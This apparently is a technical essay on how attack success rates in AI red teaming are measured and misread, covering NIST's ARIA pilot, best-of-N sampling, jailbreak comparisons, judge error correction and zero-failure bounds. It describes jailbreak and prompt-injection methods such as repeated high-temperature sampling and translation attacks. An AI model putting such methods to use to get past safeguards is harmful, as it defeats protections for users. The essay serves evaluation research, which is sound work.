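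NIST's *ARIA Design Document* separates collecting dialogues, assessing them and calculating the final scores. For the assessment, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. They assessed whether the application had violated its guardrail, as well as qualities such as how useful and natural the conversation was. The human testers filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded and how much effort it took, so they partly judged their own work. NIST also asked them whether it was obvious when an attack had succeeded, which helps to check their counts.

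### Working through one score

The pilot combined these data into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10. Despite the name, a higher score is worse. The index can cover several kinds of risk, but the pilot calculated it for only one, the risk that an application isn't valid and reliable. NIST defined validity as how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use.

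The index takes the form of a "measurement tree". Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe the design and report the same example scores. The raw answers are at the bottom of the tree, and each point above them, or node, summarises the nodes beneath it by a stated rule. In the pilot the rule was usually the mean, with some medians in field testing, and at the top it was the maximum. The scores for the application that did the Pathfinder task were:

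| Level of testing | Annotators | Human testers | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts | 0.72 | – | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Overall | | | 2.88 |

The red-teaming score is the mean of the two columns to its left, and the overall score is the highest of the three levels:

(3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88

max(0.72, 2.88, 2.36) = 2.88

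The red teamers' score of 2.24 is itself the mean of two items, 1.98 for the number of successful attacks and 2.50 for irrelevant information. The annotators' score of 3.52 is the mean of eight items, which range from 2.11 for failing to operate as claimed to 4.98 for unnatural dialogue. Recalculating the scores for all three example applications by averaging reproduces the published figures to within rounding, which confirms the averaging rule.

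Taking the maximum of the three levels is cautious, and it prevents a developer from diluting a bad red-teaming result by adding easy tests, which would be possible with the mean (1.99 here). However, the maximum doesn't change when results improve at a level that isn't the worst.

The choice between mean and median can matter just as much. In TV Spoilers, the field testers' answers gave five item scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. Their median is 5.00, which leads to a field-testing score of 4.29. That was the highest, and so worst, of the three levels, which made it the overall score. If NIST had used the mean, 3.33, field testing would have scored 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the worst level, and the overall score would have dropped to 3.55 with no change in the application. Neither choice is wrong, and the best argument for the trees is that outsiders can use them to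 check the effect of this choice, which they couldn't do if a developer published only the 4.29.

In the pilot, NIST waited until after the testing to decide which questions count towards the concept being measured. It calls this step the "crosswalk". Evaluators who have already seen the data could, even unintentionally, pick the questions that give a convenient answer. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, but NIST intends to do the crosswalk while designing the questions in future. It is also considering giving some items more weight than others.

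### Why the examples can't be ranked

The overall scores for the three example applications were 2.88 for Pathfinder, 4.29 for TV Spoilers and 6.30 for Meal Planner. NIST warns that comparisons between these scores are not meaningful, because each application does a different task. Planning a trip to Baltimore, for example, may be easier than discussing a series without giving away the plot. To separate the quality of the application from the difficulty of the task, NIST would have to give several applications the same task.

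Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty, which NIST addresses for benchmarks in a separate report, AI 800-3. This matters for Meal Planner's 6.30, which comes entirely from the preset prompts. They note that the high scores at that level rest on small samples. Meal Planner scored 3.39 and 2.80 at the other two levels, both better than TV Spoilers. To explain the gap, they suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The data can't show which explanation is right, and each would need a different fix.

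Some item scores look oddly similar across the three applications. For low-value information, they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Different models doing different tasks would be unlikely to match so closely by chance. This item's category had only two annotators and 65 annotations in the whole pilot, so the scores may reflect the annotators, or how NIST processed the data, more than the applications. An item on which every application gets the same score doesn't help distinguish good applications from bad ones.

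Comparing two versions of one application on one task makes more sense, and Greenberg and colleagues give a formal rule for it. The two trees must have the same structure and the same summary rules. Tree A then ranks at or below tree B only if its score is no higher at any node:

A ≤ B if and only if A(*k*) ≤ B(*k*) for every node *k*

Suppose a filter lowers the invented assistant's red-teaming score from 4 to 2, but raises its field-testing score from 1 to 2 because it blocks some legitimate mail. The overall score is the maximum of the individual scores, so it falls from 4 to 2, which suggests a clear improvement. However, the formal rule ranks neither version below the other, because each has a worse score on one kind of testing. A rule that can leave two versions unranked in this way is called a partial order. Someone therefore has to decide whether the protection is worth the lost mail.

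### Who decides that a guardrail failed

All these scores depend on human judgement, and the pilot offers a glimpse of how much. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes a scheme that tries to account for the subjectivity of assessors and has them begin by judging whether the application violated its guardrail. NIST published two sets of answers to that question, labelled "non-calibrated" and "calibrated":

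| Answer | Non-calibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, a violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Violations made up 29% of the clear answers in the first set (185 of 630) and 18% in the second (49 of 267). Calibrating annotators usually means getting them to apply a rule in the same way, for example by having them label the same dialogues and discuss their disagreements. The drop may mean that the annotators had been too quick to see violations and became more careful.

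The counts don't establish this. The calibrated set is just over a quarter of the size of the other and contains no undecided cases. The counts don't show whether the 267 answers were selected from the 964, produced by merging several annotators' answers, or collected in a new round of labelling. If the calibrated set left out the difficult dialogues, the rate could have changed without any annotator changing their mind. The rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing the 185 violations by all 964 answers gives 19%, almost the same as the calibrated figure. To measure the effect of calibration, NIST would need to compare the same annotators' answers on the same dialogues before and after.

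The difference is still large enough to matter when testing a defence. A change in labelling between two versions of a system, like a change in the wording of red-team instructions, could look like an improvement in the system. The safest course is to label the outputs of both versions together, without telling the annotators which is which.

Neither percentage is an attack success rate. The annotated dialogues include some with no attack, the violations can include harmless content that an application wrongly withheld, and some dialogues count more than once, since there are 964 answers for 508 dialogues. The red teamers' questionnaires come closer to providing a success rate because they record both attempts and successes. However, the published index has an item labelled "number of successful attacks" but no separate item for attempts, which would be needed to calculate the rate.

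### What a perfect defence would do to the index

The published scores can also be used to examine how the index would respond to a defence. Suppose the developer of the Pathfinder application adds a defence that works perfectly against red teamers. The annotators find no guardrail violations in red teaming, the attackers report no successes, and every other item stays the same.

A defence that stopped every attack would have lowered the index from 2.88 to 2.36, about half a point out of ten. Reducing the violation item from 3.87 to zero lowers the annotators' mean from 3.52 to about 3.03, and reducing the item for successful attacks from 1.98 to zero lowers the red teamers' mean from 2.24 to 1.25. The red-teaming score, which averages these two means, falls to 2.14. Field testing, still at 2.36, is then the worst level and sets the overall score.

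The index responds so weakly because it measures validity and reliability, and annotators judging those qualities count stilted conversation as heavily as a violation. That is reasonable for someone choosing a travel planner, but it is the wrong concept for someone testing a defence, and careful arithmetic further down the tree will not correct it.

The pilot's example results also don't compare the same application with and without a defence, so they can't show that any defence worked. The example scores draw on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, far short of the thousands NIST had in mind for field testing. NIST never intended the results as a seal of approval, and its *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. The pilot did show that answers to preset prompts, attackers and ordinary users can be recorded in one structure that lets outsiders inspect them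 and recalculate the scores. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for evaluations of this type.

A developer could adapt the same structure to test the invented assistant's filter. The concept at the top would be the theft of private files by email, and the data beneath it would come from running the same attacks with the filter on and off. Lost mail and other inconvenience to users would go in a separate tree, because taking the maximum in a shared tree could hide them.

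## What an attack success rate measures

In the invented test of the email assistant, 6 of 50 attacks succeeded, a rate of 12%. The developer wants to know how often such attacks would succeed in general, and whether the next version will resist them better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that attack success rates often can't support conclusions about questions like these, because researchers compare rates that estimate different things or are poor estimates.

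### The quantity behind the score

Statisticians call the true quantity behind an estimate the "estimand". For an attack success rate it is a probability, and Chouldechova and colleagues define it by three things. A test has only a stand-in for each:

| Part of the definition | What it settles | Its stand-in in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | What would really count as a successful attack | The judge |
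| Distribution of goals | What attackers want, and how often they want it | The list of goals the team tries |
| Conditions | The attacker's access, knowledge, resources and number of attempts | The set-up of the test |

To support a comparison, two attack success rates must estimate probabilities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Adding patients would reduce sampling error but would not make the comparison fair.

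Testing both systems with the same procedure can still give an unfair comparison, for instance if the developer of the invented assistant has trained the new version on the old test emails. A fair comparison also doesn't require identical procedures. An assistant sold in Canada needs test emails in both English and French, and the two results are comparable if both tests define theft the same way.

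### One test, four rates

In most published work, the attack success rate is the share of goals that the attacker achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Papers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal and how they combine the results.

The invented plan had one goal, the theft of a file, and ten messages that the team would send 20 times each. Suppose 24 of the 200 attempts succeed, 15 of them with one message, six with another and three with a third. The team could then report any of these rates:

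| What the team counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 24 of 200, or 12% |
| Attempts with the best message that succeeded | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Messages that worked at least once | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Goals achieved at least once | 1 of 1, or 100% |

All four are correct. The 75% is probably a little high as a forecast, because the team picked the best message after seeing the results. The team should retest that message on fresh attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the label "Top-1" inconsistently. In some papers it means that at least one attack worked on a goal, and in others it means the success rate of the single best attack across all goals.

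### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Their main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Huang's method leaves a forbidden request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It scored 0.89 on a Llama 2 model from Meta, while an established attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request scored 0.31.

Huang's method collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model selected the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated that one. The established attack got one reply per request. The scores therefore measure different things and can't show which method is more effective.

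The advantage of 392 tries is easy to calculate. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *K* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For a request that succeeds one time in a hundred, 392 attempts give 1 − 0.99^392, or 0.98. The method has become no better at any single attempt. Some other values:

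| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the success came from the settings and how much from the repetition. They took 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the larger of the two Llama 2 chat models they tried, the average success rate of a single reply stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one, which can be enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

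Chouldechova and colleagues also asked whether elaborate jailbreaks do any better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, each allowed about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of sending the plain request once. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the baseline scored 0.31, the best jailbreak 0.88, and most of the others below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature and reached 0.83. They used a different judge from Chu's, so the comparison with 0.88 is only rough. Still, anyone who reports a new jailbreak's score from 50 attempts ought to show that it beats 50 plain requests.

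Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that keeps rephrasing the request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. On one model, rephrasing led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 replies and the story was allowed one, but it trailed by 50 points when each was allowed up to five. The reply limit may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the number of separate searches in the rephrasing attack from five to one for the second comparison.

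### Why the average isn't enough

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and the average success rate over all goals doesn't determine the rate after more attempts. For example, two versions of an assistant could both have a 10% attack success rate on a single attempt, one because attacks on every goal succeed 10% of the time, and the other because attacks on one goal in ten always succeed and the rest never do. After 20 attempts per goal, the rate is 88% for the first version and still 10% for the second.

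Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this point into a method of prediction. They assume that the success probabilities of the goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its shape to a small number of attempts per goal. The rate after a large number of attempts *N* then follows from the rate after a smaller number *n*:

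rate at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The number α comes from the fitted curve. It is small when many goals are close to impossible, and the rate then climbs slowly with more attempts. For example, if the rate were 60% after 100 attempts and α were 0.4, the formula would predict 84% after 1,000.

The researchers checked such predictions in twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per goal to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which assumes each goal's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a goal that never succeeded in 100 attempts as impossible, although some of those goals succeed on the 300th. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack was weaker than another on a single attempt but ahead of it by the 15th.

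The prediction depends on the attempts being independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker will do better than predicted if they learn from each refusal, and worse if the developer closes their account after five tries.

The number of attempts a test allows should therefore depend on the threat model. Someone who wants a jailbreak can automate thousands of requests in private, so a single-attempt rate would badly understate the risk. A stranger who emails the user of the invented assistant may get a few dozen tries before the user notices. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, success rates also rose with repeated attempts. Reporting the rate at several numbers of attempts takes little extra work and lets readers pick the one that fits their own case.

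### What counts as a success

An attack success rate also depends on what the attacker must obtain for an attempt to count as a success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

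The researchers then applied eight judges from those papers to identical outputs. They ran two attacks against two older Llama models on 520 requests, which produced 2,080 replies. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 replies to the weaker attack by hand, under a written rule. By these labels the attack had succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, hardly a difference. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

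| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The story roughly met the request, but nobody would have believed it. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance with the request from a harmful consequence, and they weigh the two by severity. For weapons or hacking, a reply with steps towards the goal counts as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the text has to be plausible enough to do harm.

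Other disagreements were plain mistakes. The moderation tool checked replies without the requests, and flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs. The attack success rate also depends on the cut-off for counting a reply as harmful. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

One person assigned the human labels and couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false, so the labels are a reference point that may contain errors. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the two models was statistically significant only when the moderation tool was the judge. The stronger attack, which alters the model itself, beat the weaker one by at least 58 points under every judge. The choice of judge matters most when differences are small, as they tend to be when a developer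 compares two versions of a well-defended system.

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, choose a judge that fits it, check the judge against some human labels, and report the judge's exact instructions, version and cut-off. They also suggest trying more than one judge when making comparisons. For the invented assistant, the developer would have to say whether stealing a file counts as a successful attack if the file reaches the stranger with half its pages missing.

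### How a judge's mistakes change the score

Once the criterion is fixed, a judge can make two kinds of error, and their effect is a matter of arithmetic. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of the attempts and failures the remaining 1 − *a*, so on average:

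measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. Attacks truly succeed half the time on each, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. These scores follow if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

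0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it treats two systems alike. For example, the counts reported by Wan and colleagues imply that the moderation tool in their study wrongly flagged about 2% of the failed attacks on Llama 2 and 7% of those on Llama 3. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the two models' scores.

If the developer knows the two error rates, it can run the calculation backwards:

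*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant worries that a thief could obtain a contract in paraphrase, which a program that searches for a unique string would miss. It uses a model to judge the outgoing mail instead. On cases that people have checked, this judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. It reports that attacks succeed 40% of the time without the filter and 6% with it. The corrected rates are:

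(0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.41

(0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

The judge's errors made the filter look worse than it was. Most of the 6% were false alarms, and the true rate was about 1%.

That 1% is very sensitive to the FPR, however. If the FPR with the filter on were 0.03, the corrected rate would be 3.4%, and if it were 0.06, the rate would be zero. An FPR above 0.06 would give a negative rate, a sign that the error rates don't fit the data. The better a defence works, the more its measured score depends on the judge's false alarms.

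The correction can also make scores less accurate if the developer uses one pair of error rates for two systems. Pooling the moderation tool's errors over both Llama models and applying the formula to each gives 14% for Llama 3 and minus 5% for Llama 2. Human labels give 5.0% and 4.2%, and the uncorrected scores were closer to those figures. So people need to label a sample of outputs from each system, and from the assistant both with and without its filter.

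These labels are expensive, and correcting for a poor judge takes more of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. If they were 0.55 and 0.45, for example, a one-point change in the measured rate would change the corrected rate by ten points.

A judge that misses most successful attacks makes the measured success rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that checked the work of transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the types of fault that occurred. With a judge that weak, a measured rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper gives this range as an illustration, because it measured the share of fault types the judge recognised, not the share of individual cases. A measured rate of zero would provide almost no information about the true rate.

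### How bad the judges are

Published judges usually come with evidence that they agree with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether this agreement holds when a model is under attack, using 6,642 human labels of replies from four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four established judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy varied with the attack and the model, and several judges could agree and all be wrong.

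To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals and made the sample harder to judge. The judges would probably score much better if tested on everything a model produces. But the flagged replies are the ones counted as successful attacks, so mistakes on them directly affect the attack success rate.

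Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and the attacker gets 20 tries at a goal. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, even if the model never misbehaves. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which makes a huge number of slightly altered attempts, had the lowest rate after a correction for false alarms.

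Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when they sent 50 unchanged requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. On a single try, none succeeded. After 100 tries, all 50 had succeeded according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, and 25 according to a stricter model judge. Some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant. Such replies may have inflated the 0.83 score that Chouldechova and colleagues got by repeating plain requests, since a very high temperature tends to produce garbled text. Even so, the 25 successes suggest that one refusal is weak evidence of safety.

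The phrase-matching judge performed worst on an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, while the stricter judge gave it 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

Programs that judge agents by their actions can fail just as badly. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a test of agents that read email and files and query databases. The test's scoring program counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. The equivalent mistake for the invented assistant would be to count every email it sends as a theft. The program's rule gave a success rate of 21.7% on 258 recorded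 runs, but the rate fell to 1.2% when Shaw also checked what the agent had done with the tool.

A judge should also not know which result the experimenter expects. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier experiment and found that the scoring program took into account whether a run contained an attack. If an agent completed a two-step task exactly as the user had authorised, the program could call it harmless in a clean run but a successful attack in a run with poisoned tool descriptions. Rescoring without that information changed 58 verdicts to harmless and left three real leaks of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. Any team can easily run the same check by keeping the recorded behaviour the same, changing only the label that says whether there was an attack, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

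### Test items that don't test the goal

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate is misleading if the test requests are badly chosen. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which those policies don't prohibit on any reasonable reading. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong, but the answer counts as a successful attack.

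Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two. Many requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, and gave no details of the campaign. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for two OpenAI models, but the requests don't support their conclusion that the models were especially weak there despite an explicit ban.

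Even when the requests are valid, categories of harm are difficult to compare because one set of requests may be harder than another, as with the applications in NIST's pilot. The comparison makes more sense if each set reflects what people ask a deployed system, because the rates then describe how often the system fails in use.

In tests of agents, the test item includes the agent's environment. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, where the attacker's text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it had to pay. The agent then failed the user's task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Another benchmark forced the attacker's tool on the agent. When the tool was no longer forced on it, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

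Faults in a test can also make the attack success rate too low. In the test Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 malicious instructions never reached the agent because of a fault in the software that was supposed to place them, but the test still counted all 43 as attacks. An agent can't obey an instruction it never receives, so this fault alone would make almost any system look safe. One model still had an attack success rate of 62.8%, largely because of the faulty scoring rule. In the repaired test, it read the malicious text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it, so the rate fell to zero. Shaw doesn't treat such a result as proof of robustness, because the attacks weren't designed to beat the system under test.

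Before trusting a low score for the hypothetical assistant, the team should confirm from the logs that the assistant opened each malicious email. The team should also confirm that the assistant could have sent the file, since a broken mail server would stop every theft.

### Red teaming that needs no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise only red teaming that produces numbers for comparison. Red teaming done for discovery doesn't need a distribution of goals or a fixed number of attempts, but the team still has to judge success correctly. If the invented assistant sends a stranger an attachment, someone has to open it and check that it is the contract.

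## How much a test without failures can show

When no attack in a test succeeds, the measured attack success rate is zero, and so is the usual error bar. The standard error of a measured rate *p* from *n* attempts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is zero when *p* is zero, whether the team made ten attempts or ten thousand. Such formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. A developer whose assistant resisted every attack needs another way to estimate how high the true rate might be.

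### The rule of three

One way is to ask how high the true rate would have to be for a clean result to be surprising. With *p* as the true rate, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is again (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* independent attempts with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation once *n* is above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

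| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound | Possible failures per million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | Up to 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Up to 300 |

The rule is well established in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons claimed to have operated on a series of patients without a death or complication. AI developers now report similar results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, or 23,000 successes per million attacks. The result is good, but it doesn't show that prompt injection in browsers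 is solved.

The bound is a limit, and using it as a forecast can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one filter stops all of 100 attacks and another stops all of 10,000. Their bounds differ a hundredfold only because the tests differ in size. A developer who multiplied each bound by the cost of a theft would conclude, without any evidence, that the first filter is a hundred times as dangerous. Drug regulators have met the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make side effects that nobody saw in a trial look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead of conservative, by stating what one believed before the test and using the whole range of uncertainty in the decision.

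The 95% means that a system whose true rate was at the bound would pass the test only 5% of the time. The chance that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test.

### What a clean result does to the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, brings prior belief into the calculation by comparing two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk", a prompt draws a harmful reply with probability *p*₁. Under "acceptable risk" the probability is *p*₀, which she usually sets at half of *p*₁. The odds are the probability of elevated risk divided by the probability of acceptable risk. A clean result on *n* independent prompts multiplies them by:

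[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

When a system passes a test, the odds that it has elevated risk are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a system with elevated risk passes divided by the chance that an acceptable one does. If the harm rate is 1% for a system with elevated risk and 0.5% for an acceptable one, each prompt without a failure multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. It takes 138 such prompts to halve the odds and 458 to cut them tenfold. Someone who started out thinking elevated and acceptable risk equally likely would put the probability of elevated risk at 33% after 138 prompts without a failure and 9% after 458.

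The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Elevated / acceptable rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% / 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. If it passes all 520 prompts, the odds that it has the higher rate fall to 77% of their original value, which lowers the probability from 50% to 44%. A system with the higher rate would pass the whole test 59% of the time.

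The relevant column depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur's rule is to deploy only if the odds of elevated risk are below 1/*L*, where *L* is the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs the test to cut those odds a hundredfold. At a harm rate of 1%, that takes 915 prompts without a failure, which is fewer than some existing benchmarks contain. At 0.01%, it takes 92,097.

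Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a fixed testing budget. If a laboratory can run 100,000 independent prompts, a result with no failures can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 14 in a million. Relabelling or combining the results afterwards can't raise the ceiling. A stricter judge can help, because it counts more replies as harmful and so raises the rate that the test is meant to detect. For harms rarer than the limit, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

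Kaur's figures depend on her choice to compare each rate with half of itself. That choice matters a lot for common harms but much less for rare ones. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds of a 1% rate fall about 14-fold relative to a 0.5% rate, but more than a hundredfold relative to a 0.01% rate. Even if the alternative were a system that never fails, the same result would only reduce the odds of a 0.1% rate to 59% of their previous value. The objection therefore weakens Kaur's exact numbers more than her pessimism about rare harms.

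### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

Suppose the test finds exactly one harmful reply in *n* prompts. The odds are then multiplied by:

(*p*₁/*p*₀) × [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^(*n* − 1)

With *p*₀ at half of *p*₁, the failure itself doubles the odds, and the *n* − 1 clean prompts pull them back down. For 520 prompts, the formulas give:

| Elevated / acceptable rate | Failures expected under elevated risk | Clean sheet multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
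|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% / 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the bottom row, a failure in 520 prompts is unlikely under either hypothesis, so a test without failures hardly changes the odds of elevated risk. A failure would nearly double those odds, because it is twice as likely if the risk is elevated. This is why one failure can change the odds more than a test without failures when the harm is rare.

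For common harms, a test without failures is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a rate of 1%, a system with elevated risk should have produced about five failures, so seeing none is strong evidence against elevated risk. Kaur puts this at 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is a little odd, because at this rate a single failure is also evidence for acceptable risk. It is fewer than either hypothesis predicts, and closer to the 2.6 expected from the safer system. A test without failures outweighs a failure that still suggests elevated risk only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

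Whatever the rate of harm, one confirmed failure shows that the system can fail. Kaur treats whether a system can fail and how often it fails as separate questions, and warns against comparing a number from one with a number from the other.

### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The same calculation works for a red team that adapts its attacks, if each whole campaign counts as one trial. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure in a system with elevated risk, and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. A campaign that finds no failure multiplies the odds that the system has elevated risk by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

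Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is risky fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). A fixed benchmark on which risky systems fail 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones fail 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. Two independent campaigns of this kind that both find nothing would lower the odds by a factor of 81.

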